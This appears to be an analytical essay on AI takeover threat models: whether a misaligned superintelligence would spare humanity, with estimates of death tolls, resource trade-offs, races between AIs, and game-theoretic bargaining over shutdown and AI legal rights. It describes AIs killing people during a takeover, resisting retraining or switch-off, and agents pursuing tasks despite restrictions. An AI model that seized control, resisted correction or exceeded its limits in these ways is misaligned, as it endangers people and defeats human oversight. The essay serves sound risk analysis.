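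Greenblatt's estimate depends on what the AI preserves. Protecting Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people alive in shelters would use a smaller share. Keeping people only as uploads (computer emulations of their brains) might take about a trillionth or even less. But Greenblatt counts uploading as death for anyone who doesn't agree to it and wouldn't accept it on reflection.

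Both totals are guesses, but the conclusion would change only if they were far too low. The AI would have to be delayed by about 5,000 years to lose even a millionth of the reachable universe.

The same resource losses look very different in absolute terms. The table uses assumed values of 20 billion reachable galaxies, 100 billion stars per galaxy, and eight billion people.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the endowment | Galaxies | Stars per person |
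|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's figure for uploads only | One trillionth | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| A month's delay | One part in 60 billion | 0.25 | 3 |
| A year's delay | One part in five billion | 3 | About 40 |
| Greenblatt's upper figure for preserving Earth | One billionth | 20 | 250 |

Slower probes would reduce the absolute loss. A billionth of the 4.1 billion galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's highest estimate is about four galaxies, which contain 400 billion stars. That is still an enormous amount to give up for one inhabited planet. Whether an AI would do so depends on whether it cares enough about humans to give up a share of its resources or only a fixed amount.

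### Guarding the survivors

Soares thinks an indifferent AI would kill everyone partly because of energy and time, and partly because survivors might build a rival superintelligence. The AI could try to prevent this by watching everyone, but Soares expects people to try to get around the surveillance, and he thinks killing them would be much easier.

Shulman replies in the same discussion that several superintelligent AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with human bodies, let alone compared with a trillionth of the AI's resources. The guards would be more copies of systems that the AI already used everywhere else. If each person had ten guards, and each guard used a kilowatt, ten times as much as a human body, guarding eight billion people would take 80 trillion watts, or two parts in 10^13 of the Sun's output.

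Taking away people's technology would make the guards' job easier. But as one commenter points out, most people depend on global supply chains and might die without them, so the AI would also have to supply food and shelter. Soares accepts that he shouldn't call the outcome death if humans survived with primitive technology and never left the solar system, but he thinks this is unlikely.

The chance that the guards fail matters more than the power they use. If survivors had a one-in-a-billion chance of building a rival that took everything, the AI would lose 20 galaxies on average, about as much as it would lose by waiting five years. This loss also grows in proportion to the size of the universe, so a larger universe doesn't make it any easier to ignore.

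Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He gives no calculation, and nobody has experience of guarding against risks that small. But the AI in this case would control the factories, power supply and communications that a rival would need. The danger would also shrink once the AI's probes had left. A rival that appeared decades later might still do great damage in the solar system, but it couldn't overtake probes already travelling close to the speed of light.

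Another commenter argues that the AI would have more to fear from its own successors than from anything humans built, since it would be far better than humans at building superintelligences. Someone replies that it could have both problems. That is true, but an AI that could reliably control its own successors would probably have little trouble with whatever humans built in secret.

### When sparing humans becomes expensive

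The reasoning so far applies to a single AI with no competitors. If several AIs were racing to claim the universe, a delay that barely reduced their combined gains could be disastrous for any one of them.

If two AIs have equally large industries that double every five days, and one stops growing for a month to protect Earth, the other will double six times and have 64 times as much industry. If they then divide the universe in proportion to their industry, the first will get about 1.5% of it instead of half. That loss is nearly 30 billion times what an AI with no rivals would lose from a month's delay.

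If both had stopped for the month, together they would have lost only one part in 60 billion, and each would still have half of the rest. So they have a very good reason to agree to wait, provided each can check that the other is keeping its word. Greenblatt lists a race between AIs that can't coordinate as one of the main cases where a slight wish to keep humans alive would not be enough.

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, there may be no race in which sparing humans would set an AI back. Even if several AIs cooperated, they could agree to divide up everything, including Earth, without consulting us.

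Impatience could have a similar effect even without a rival. An AI that valued each year 10% less than the one before would lose almost 1% of the value of its plans by delaying them all for a month. That is about 500 million times the share of galaxies that moves out of reach in that month. Such an AI would care less about distant galaxies, and Greenblatt expects impatient AIs to be less likely to take over and more willing to make deals. But one that had already taken over might be unwilling to slow its industry for us.

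The AI might also want Earth in particular. Christiano's example is an AI that cares about turning this planet into a giant data centre. Other planets would then be poor substitutes, and the number of galaxies would not affect how much the AI gave up by leaving Earth alone. The AI could still keep people alive elsewhere, but it would have to move them and build them a place to live.

### Deaths during a takeover and after it

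Almost all these costs arise only once the AI is in control. An AI that is still fighting for power might kill people because it expects this to help it win, even if looking after them later would take few resources.

Christiano thinks this is especially plausible for weak AIs. A weak AI might threaten to kill large numbers of people unless humans gave in, and then carry out the threat. It might also find it hard to make people harmless without killing them. He thinks a very powerful AI would gain only a negligible advantage by killing people. Greenblatt agrees that weaker AIs would probably kill a larger fraction of people, since they would find it harder to be sure of winning by gentler means.

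Killing humans can also help an AI that has won only part of the power it wants, because they might still threaten its position. Failed takeover attempts can be deadly too. With many rogue AIs, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic, even if it never came close to ruling the world. But an AI might hold back from killing because it temporarily needed human allies.

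Greenblatt gives separate estimates for each way people might die, assuming that misaligned AIs do take over:

- He puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at about 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%. People might die because the AI boiled the oceans, used the biosphere for material or took Earth apart.
- If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.
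- He gives an 8% chance that AIs kill many people because they actively want to, or want to change people in ways that amount to death, and a 4% chance that this causes extinction. An AI might pick up such a desire because humans were so prominent in its training, though he thinks it would probably settle on less specific goals after reflection.

A superintelligence would lose little by sparing humans, but this matters mainly for deaths from industrial expansion. Those deaths would be a side effect, so an AI with even a slight wish to avoid them might accept a month's delay. That wish probably wouldn't stop an AI that needed to kill to win, or one that wanted people dead. An AI could therefore kill billions of people while it was weak, even if it would lose very little by keeping the survivors alive once it was strong.

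## Would a slight concern for humans be enough to save them?

Yudkowsky compared Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion in reply to the specific claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He says this claim is common among people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

The comparison is a good answer to that claim. Arnault can afford to give away $77, but that alone doesn't make him do it. Random generosity wouldn't help either. If he spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

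But Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, as Yudkowsky says, so the comparison doesn't show what an AI would do if it cared about humans a little. Yudkowsky suggests that the solar system's size would then be irrelevant, because anyone who could make an AI care about humans wouldn't need it to be large. That is true of an AI that cares a lot, but when concern is very slight, wealth can determine whether it is enough. If someone would give a billionth of their wealth to keep a stranger alive, a millionaire would give a tenth of a cent and Arnault would give $170.

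### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us*, he concludes that even tiny preferences about humans, for or against, would matter more than that gain. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, being fair to fictional characters, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects most minds to have similarly messy preferences, and thinks there are many ways for an AI to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that made it. He could accept a probability as low as 50% that an AI would care slightly, but not 10%.

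In a longer exchange with Soares, Christiano explains that by concern he means caring whether weak creatures get what they want. Someone who cares about cows in this sense wants the actual cows to do well, and wouldn't be satisfied if they were replaced by better-designed cow-shaped objects. Christiano thinks humans as a whole would spend well over a millionth of their resources on this. So anyone confident that AIs will spend less than a trillionth is confident that they will be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we know.

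One species is a small sample, and a sceptic could say that we ask whether an AI would be kind only because we happen to be kind ourselves. Christiano replies that any creature about to build a powerful AI would ask this, whether or not the creature was kind. The sceptic's objection would be stronger if humans had assumed that AIs would love art because humans do.

He also argues that messy preferences make some kindness more likely. If an AI's preferences had a thousand independent parts, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was. Real preferences are unlikely to be so independent. Training would also put little pressure on the AI to lose a concern that affected only a trillionth of what it did. The objection he finds most persuasive is that evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors weren't very clever, whereas developers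 keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. He thinks this continued training would eliminate kindness only if being kind made the AI do worse in training.

Our treatment of animals is a test of the human example, and it supports both sides. Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after cars arrived, and that many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. Christiano says people kill cows because they gain something by it, and wouldn't do so for an arbitrarily small gain. Factory farming fits this description, since most people have some concern for farm animals but still buy the cheaper meat. Humans' slight concern for animals seems real, but it seems to protect them only when people have to give up very little.

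### Caring about the wrong thing

Soares thinks making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In his view, the difficulty lies in what the AI cares about, not how much. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research similarly argues that if an AI had the right kind of concern in any amount, developers would only need to strengthen it, and alignment would be fairly easy.

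That doesn't quite follow, because developers might not be able to find a faint concern inside an AI, or to strengthen it without changing it. Aligning an AI also requires developers to produce the right concern reliably, whereas people could survive a takeover by getting lucky once.

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he expects that present-day humans would not be the best version of what it cared about. He compares this with people who decide to preserve nature and also end the suffering of wild animals. What they preserved might be very different from nature as it was. Similarly, an AI that liked humans might replace them with an improved version, which Soares doesn't count as sparing them.

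An AI could also satisfy a slight concern for humans with substitutes that take fewer resources. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes observes that a plush toy can partly satisfy a wish for a pet. Another, on Redwood Research's blog, expects that any human-related goal that survived in an AI that had taken over would nearly always produce something like crude simulated humans who praise the AI's work all day.

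Soares says he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, the trillionth of an AI's resources that could have spared actual humans might go to a slightly different project for humans rather than to gaining another galaxy. Sparing us would take few resources, but that doesn't help if the substitutes may take just as few. An AI with vast resources could do both by creating improved humans elsewhere and leaving the originals alone. But if it wanted to improve the people who already existed, it would have to choose.

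Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes asking those you help what they want. If people tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures regarded the help as no better than murder, they would normally try something else. They could do this without a complete theory of what was good for the creatures. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

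Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that the concept of kindness would survive much reflection. He imagines someone from a pre-modern society who is shocked to learn that future people do nothing for the gods in the sky. Those people have stopped using the concept of gods without becoming cruel, and an AI might likewise stop using the concept of "what humans want". Christiano uses respect for the gods as an example to support his own view. People do still spend a lot on looking after old temples, though the temples' gods, if they existed, might have wanted something else.

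Christiano's argument that an AI could plausibly have some concern for something human-like is stronger than the case against it. It is less clear that this concern would let existing people live lives they would choose. Commenters on Greenblatt's notes suggest, for example, that a slightly kind AI might upload everyone without asking, reasoning that they would want this after a month's thought. Greenblatt thinks that caring about people naturally includes not uploading those who regard it as death, and that keeping them physically alive would take few extra resources.

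### A share or a fixed amount?

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that an AI that cares slightly about actual humans would not necessarily give them a small share of its resources. If preserving Earth means losing one galaxy, the AI gives up a hundred billion stars, even if that is only a billionth of what it can reach. The commenter compares the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Even a shopper who likes variety might buy their five favourite fruits and no apples, if apples rank tenth.

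Greenblatt replies that this is a slight preference, not slight caring. By slight caring he means being willing to give up roughly a trillionth or a billionth of one's resources, even after learning how much that would buy. He thinks humans often behave like this, and says that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

The disagreement involves two kinds of concern. An AI with absolute concern values human survival at a fixed number of stars, K. An AI with relative concern will give up a fixed share, s, of whatever it has. Let E be the number of stars the AI can reach. Sparing humans may require giving up a fixed number of stars, c, as when the AI leaves us a sun, or a share of the reachable stars, p, as when it delays its expansion.

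| | Sparing humans takes c stars | Sparing humans takes a share p |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute concern | Humans live if K > c, whatever the size of the universe | Humans live if K > pE, which fails in a large enough universe |
| Relative concern | Humans live if s > c/E, which holds in a large enough universe | Humans live if s > p, whatever the size of the universe |

Delay would probably be by far the larger loss, so the right-hand column matters most. In that column, a bigger universe would lead the AI to exterminate humans if its concern for them is absolute, but would make no difference if its concern is relative.

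A commenter on Redwood Research's blog gives figures for an AI with absolute concern. The AI assigns −1 to each human death and +1,000 to each star it can use, so killing eight billion people is as bad, by its standards, as losing eight million stars. It would give up one star to spare us, but it would kill us rather than give up a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which it values 12,500 times as much as everyone alive.

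The commenter suggests that an AI that values each person as much as a thousandth of a star might slow its industrial expansion to save humans. But delay would lose it about three galaxies a year, so it would wait only about 14 minutes. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person as much as about three stars. In a smaller universe, the same AI could protect us. If it could reach fewer than about five million galaxies, instead of 20 billion, a month's delay would lose it fewer than the eight million stars that humanity is worth to it, and it would wait.

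Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks the absolute loss rules out the survival of anyone the AI hasn't uploaded. Keeping one person in minimal comfort might tie up 8,000 kilograms of matter. If that matter were made into an extremely advanced computer, it could do as much in a second as all of today's computers could do in about three billion years. Yet keeping everyone alive would tie up only about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass. Both descriptions are right, and an AI's behaviour would depend on whether it cared about the absolute loss or the proportional one.

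### What could make concern relative

Diminishing returns can turn an absolute concern into a relative one. Suppose an AI's utility is the base-10 logarithm of the number of stars it controls, plus a fixed bonus B if humans survive. Giving up a share p of the stars then lowers its utility by

−log₁₀(1 − p) ≈ 0.43p.

E doesn't appear in this formula, so the loss is the same in any universe. A month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion of the reachable stars, which lowers the AI's utility by about seven trillionths. The AI would accept the delay if B were a hundred-billionth, meaning that human survival mattered to it a hundred-billionth as much as having ten times as many stars. Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithm often fitted the choices of current models, which is weak evidence that AIs might value things this way.

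The commenter who wrote about peaches says Greenblatt needs an assumption like this one. Greenblatt denies it and points to motives that aren't only about how matter ends up arranged. An AI that cared only about that arrangement would have no reason to favour humans just because they were using some of the matter first. But an AI might also care about how it treats those who already exist, as most people do. People who won't rob a neighbour don't usually base that decision on how much money they could take.

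Relative concern could also come from a compromise. An AI's preferences might work like a committee whose members divide its resources in proportion to their votes. If a member with a billionth of the votes wanted humans to live, its share would be enough to save them, however large the universe was. The commenter accepts that people and committees sometimes work like this, but thinks it a poor description of an AI trained with rewards. And if an AI divided everything equally among more than 60 billion causes, humanity's share would be smaller than what the AI would lose by delaying for a month.

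Some commenters regard relative concern as a human error. People often pay about the same to prevent a small harm as a much larger one of the same kind, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks an advanced AI is particularly unlikely to share this habit, because ignoring quantities in general would badly damage its abilities. That is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to count correctly, but it doesn't show that the AI would be willing to trade away anything for a large enough gain, since an engineer can be excellent at arithmetic and still refuse to let anyone die for a cheaper bridge.

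An AI might have real concern for humans when asked about it, yet fail to act on that concern in practice. The commenter who mentioned peaches points out that a long plan gives an AI many chances to switch to something it wants more. If it had a 90% chance of keeping to a plan to preserve Earth at each of 50 steps, it would complete the plan about one time in 200. Greenblatt accepts a version of this worry, since human organisations hardly ever act on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work. But he thinks an AI in charge of a huge industrial expansion might be better placed to act on them.

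Competition between AIs could also remove the concern. Eli Tyre, in a discussion of the same dispute on LessWrong, argues that AIs which build other AIs will be subject to something like natural selection, and that slivers of kindness are especially likely to disappear. Greenblatt's answer is that an AI with any long-term goal can pursue power first and its goal later, so selection needn't remove the goal. This works for a goal that can wait, such as making art, but an AI would have to protect humans near the start of the competition, when its rivals could gain most from its delay.

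### Small preferences against humans

Christiano points out that a tiny preference could also lead an AI to kill us, and he lists AIs that just don't like humans very much among the possible causes of our deaths. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for us would not spare us if it also had a slightly stronger wish to see us gone.

Hostility is probably less likely than slight kindness. Developers reward AIs for helping people, and Christiano thinks an AI would gain little from spite during training.

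An AI could also destroy us without any ill will. The commenter with the peaches lists other things an AI might slightly want to do with Earth, such as making it beautiful, saving its ecosystem, ridding it of cancer, or getting everyone to obey the law. Any of these might kill everyone if taken far enough. The commenter asks why an AI that acts on slight motives would act on its concern for humans and not on these.

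Greenblatt replies that keeping people alive takes few resources, even if the AI does something destructive to the planet. An AI with several slight wishes could satisfy them all, for example by turning Earth into a garden and housing the people elsewhere, or by making its gardens on other planets. Its wishes would conflict with ours only if they were about people themselves, such as a wish to make every living person happier by rewiring their brains. Another commenter adds that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as about humans. It would then have to protect whole ecosystems, not just people in shelters, so a slight concern is less likely to be enough.

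### Putting numbers on it

In his estimates for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He starts with the deaths that industrial expansion would cause. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough to prevent these deaths, because the AIs are impatient, competing or disorganised. This gives a roughly 70% chance (85% × 80%) that the AIs prevent them.

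He also sees about a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. Since this would probably overcome those obstacles, he lowers the 20% to 15%. The AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more. He therefore puts the chance that industry kills a large fraction of people at 25% and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%.

Combining this with Greenblatt's 5% for the takeover itself and 4% for AIs that actively want people dead or altered gives about a 22% chance of extinction if the risks are independent. Greenblatt's own estimate is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points to the expected share of people killed. Overall, he expects about half of all people to die.

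The 85% covers any motive to keep humans alive, not only the AI's own concern for them. Greenblatt attributes about 60% of the figure's plausibility to trade, in which someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would make it worthwhile for the AI to spare us. In a later comment, he put the chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, give up more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive at about 35%. That amount would cover a delay of about six months. The table shows how the result changes with the chance of a motive, holding fixed his 15% chance that a motive falls short.

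| Estimate | Chance of a slight motive | Chance that it exists and is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, concern or trade | 85% | 72% |
| Greenblatt's later figure, concern alone | 35% | 30% |
| Commenter with the star figures, concern or trade | 10–15% | 9–13% |

With the numbers in the last row, industrial expansion would kill most people in nearly nine cases out of ten. That commenter gives only a 1% chance that training would make the AI care about humans, arguing that if developers had managed to instil real concern, the AI wouldn't have taken over in the first place. This argument is persuasive for strong concern but much less so for slight concern, because an AI that would give up a trillionth of the universe for humans still wants the rest and could take over anyway.

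In his later comment, Greenblatt also raised his estimate to about 35% for the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity or does something similarly bad to them. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

Several commenters think Greenblatt underestimates how many people an AI would kill during a takeover. He bases his view partly on human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of the population. The commenters reply that an AI, unlike a coup leader, wouldn't need people to rule over. Greenblatt answers that leaders of mineral-rich countries don't need many citizens either, and that mass killing before an AI had secured its position might provoke a stronger response. Another commenter worries that an AI might start a nuclear war to make its takeover easier. Greenblatt replies that even a large nuclear war would probably kill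 less than a quarter of humanity.

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin argues that an AI takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People would fight back as the oceans boiled, and either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die while the rest survived, the AI's preference for sparing humans would have to fall in a narrow range, strong enough to make it choose a non-lethal takeover but too weak to stop it from killing billions by accident afterwards. Levin compares this pattern to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few fall in between.

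The range between too little concern and enough may be wider than this suggests. By Greenblatt's figures, preserving Earth's environment might take a thousand times the resources needed to keep people only as uploads. An AI with enough concern for uploads but not for the environment might save only some people, or save them in a form that many would refuse. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, but it applies only if people can still resist when the damage begins, because a superintelligence that had already disarmed everyone wouldn't need to exterminate them.

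Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh galaxies against human lives. He says models that defy people today often seem deluded or seem to be playing a malicious character, and a future AI might turn on humanity even at great risk to itself. If he is right, weighing an AI's slight concern for humans against what it would gain by killing them will sometimes fail to predict what it does. But many of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 look different, because the agents kept pursuing an ordinary task despite a restriction.

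Levin's overall estimate, which doesn't assume a takeover, is a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. Counting only the first two outcomes as takeovers, and assuming that half of humanity dies in the second, gives the same figure. But a takeover could also kill almost nobody. If a fifth of the cases in the 63% outcome were takeovers like this, the expected share of people killed in a takeover would fall from 89% to about 67%.

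## Could cooperation be worth more to the AI than extermination?

An AI that didn't care about people might still leave them alive because it wanted to trade with them or preferred a settlement to a war. Humans who dislike each other often trade and settle. But most of what economists and political scientists know about trade and war comes from studying parties that could seriously hurt each other, and a superintelligence might be certain to win a war against humans.

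### What the weaker side can sell

People who expect AIs to trade with us often appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns |
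|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. In the time each country takes to make 10 hotdogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns and Sylvania 15, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hotdog. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45. Both save time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both goods.

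This arithmetic assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive and keep their kitchens. Suppose instead that kitchens are scarce and Freedonia can send its own cooks to take over the Sylvanian ones. In the 45 hours that the Sylvanians needed to make 45 hotdogs, Freedonian cooks could make 75. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of work, whereas conquest gives it 45 hours in a second kitchen. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European arrival in the Americas, where the newcomers could gain more by taking the land than by trading with the people who lived on it.

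Soares also gives the example of horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived. Somebody would presumably have hired a horse at some price, but if that price didn't cover its hay, its owner did better to send it to the glue factory. Comparative advantage implies that some exchange is worthwhile, but not that the weaker side can live on what it earns. Soares applies the same reasoning to our bodies, and expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

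Trade protects people from an indifferent AI only if their work is worth more to it than what it could produce with the energy, land and matter that keep them alive, minus the trouble of seizing those resources. These quantities all concern a single planet, so the number of galaxies doesn't affect the comparison.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think this condition could hold for a long time. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 instead, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI can copy itself, so it wouldn't be short of time, but it might be short of computer chips. If it wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible, it might pay people to maintain its servers so it could use every chip to look for primes. People don't need chips to live, and the AI could pay them with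 something it produces easily, such as vaccine formulas.

This argument would fail if the AI were short of energy instead, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. That is a large concession, because an AI that is short of chips can use energy and matter to build more of them, and an AI with mature technology could probably build robots to maintain them. A shortage of chips could make human workers valuable for some years after AIs overtake them, but it seems unlikely to last while an AI settles the galaxy.

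*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that we would trade with ants if we could, in answer to the common objection that an AI would no more trade with us than we do with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops or carry glue into a crack. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, and Grace guesses that $5 would be enough to hire it. Judging by how quickly meat ants strip a carcass, such a colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor every day, a job for which a human cleaner would charge about $35 an hour.

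We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. AIs can talk to us, so Grace concludes that ants are a poor comparison for us. She concedes that the comparison may also overstate our usefulness to AIs, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AIs will probably be able to do everything people can eventually. But she thinks AIs could become very powerful before then.

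She also notes that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain. This offer is worth at most the effort of removing the creature by force. An AI that was sure to win would need far less than a quarter of a galaxy's resources to remove people, but it might lose that much by delaying its expansion for a month to spare them. A promise not to resist would therefore not make up for the delay, though people have more to offer an AI that might lose.

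### Bargaining with an AI that might lose

War destroys things, so both sides would do better to agree in advance to the outcome they expect from it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them. He imagined two parties dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that.

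*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies Fearon's model to AIs with roughly human power. The model includes the humans' choices, since they can also attack or make a better offer, whereas Shulman compared only the AI's payoffs from cooperation and attack.

Suppose an AI would win with a probability of 0.6 and the war would destroy a tenth of everything. If both sides value resources in proportion to their amount, the AI expects 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the total from war, and humans expect 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.54 and 0.64 is better than war for both. More generally, if the AI wins with probability p and war destroys a share w, the deals that both prefer lie between

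p(1 − w) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − w).

The difference between these two numbers is always w, so the more a war would destroy, the more room there is for agreement. There is also more room if people prefer a guarantee of one star to a 60% chance of death and a 40% chance of billions of galaxies, as most surely would, though an AI that knew this could offer them less.

War can still happen if the two sides disagree about who would win. If both parties in Fearon's example were certain of victory, each would demand at least $80 of the $100. A much smaller disagreement would be enough in the AI's case. If humans thought the AI's chance of winning was 0.48 instead of 0.6, they would concede at most 0.532, and the AI would fight.

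Talking may not help, because each side gains by misrepresenting its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, many Russians underestimated Japan's forces. Fearon points out that if Japan had announced that its forces were better than they looked, Russia would have had no reason to believe it. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI whose best weapon was an undiscovered flaw in computer security would be in the same position.

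Goldstein expects disagreements between AIs and humans to be unusually large, because a score on a test of AI capabilities doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and no such war has ever happened. Many people may also see no reason to bargain with AIs because they assume AIs will always be obedient tools.

### When the AI grows stronger

Even if both sides agree about the odds, the odds may change. Suppose the AI accepts a deal that gives it 0.6 of everything, and its chance of winning later rises to 0.99. War is then worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 to the AI, so it will no longer settle for 0.6. Humans can still avoid a war, but only by accepting 0.109 or less.

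Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a lasting agreement to a war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can force that side to keep its word. The problem arises even if the AI is sincere when it makes the deal, as long as it will later do whatever best serves its goals.

Humans can see this in advance. Fighting now is worth 0.36 to them, over three times the most they can expect after the AI has grown stronger, so they have a reason to attack while they still might win. An AI that expects them to attack has a reason to strike first. In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack by its rival. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

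The AI could try to prevent an attack by letting humans have everything until the balance of power shifts. If the period before the shift accounts for a fraction f of all the value at stake, the most that humans can get from peace is

f + 0.109(1 − f).

This is better for them than fighting now only if f is more than about 0.28. But most of the cosmic endowment is many millions of years away, so f is close to zero, and no concession the AI made in the next few years would be enough.

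A gradual shift is less dangerous, because the two sides can adjust their agreement as they go. Goldstein thinks AI capabilities could jump suddenly, especially if AIs speed up AI development. He therefore recommends capping increases in capability.

Some concessions would shift the balance of power. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI in the next negotiation, and letting the AI improve itself would weaken humans, so Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either. An off switch can't be divided, but Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems too. The two sides could easily divide the galaxies, but they would find it hard to keep to the division.

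### Where the size of the universe drops out

Doubling the number of galaxies leaves every share unchanged, just as it doesn't change the AI's own choice between cooperation and attack. The AI would still want at least 0.54 of the total at first and 0.891 later, so the size of the universe doesn't affect the commitment problem.

This assumes that war destroys a share of everything, as it might if, for example, there was a one-in-ten chance that the fighting would leave nobody able to settle space. But if war damaged only Earth, the loss would be fixed. Suppose it was worth as much as one of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. The range of deals that both sides preferred to war would then be one galaxy wide, and a disagreement of one in 20 billion about the odds of winning would be enough to eliminate it. In that case, a bigger universe makes peace more fragile if both sides value every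 galaxy equally.

A war over control needn't end in extermination, even if humans lose. Much depends on whether both sides observe limits. Human enemies often respect limits they never negotiated, such as stopping at a coastline, because each can see where the other will expect it to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious solutions focal points. Goldstein worries that a war between humans and AIs would have few of them. An AI may have no civilians or cities, in which case humans couldn't offer to spare them in exchange for the AI sparing theirs.

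Goldstein illustrates the danger with a game. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If one fights a limited war and the other a total war, the first gets nothing and the second gets 0.3. So a side has reason to fight a limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Goldstein suggests giving AIs physical territory, which would make them more like a human opponent.

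### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could make peace more attractive to both sides. At present, an AI is the property of the company that made it. A company that discovers its AI has the wrong goals will want to retrain it or switch it off, and the AI will want to prevent this. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000.

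A contract between humans and the AI not to attack each other would be useless, because after a successful attack the victim would have no court left to enforce it. Threats of punishment would also fail to deter the AI as long as it expected humans to switch it off anyway.

Giving AIs a right not to be switched off would not be enough either. Suppose humans get 5,000 by exploiting an AI that doesn't resist. They could give up 1,500 to treat it better. The AI would do better by obeying than by rebelling, and humans would still have more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if exploitation were worth only 3,999 to humans, no deal would be possible, because the AI would want more than 1,000 and humans would be willing to give up less than 999. Such a right also takes from humans whatever it gives the AI, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will respect it for long.

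Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as companies can. An AI could then sell a vaccine formula in return for computing power. A court could enforce the sale, because neither side would overthrow the court over something so small. In their model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges it has more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack.

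Repeated dealings don't always lead to peace. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again tomorrow doesn't deter either of them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem only because they assume that trade will eventually be worth more than a successful ambush.

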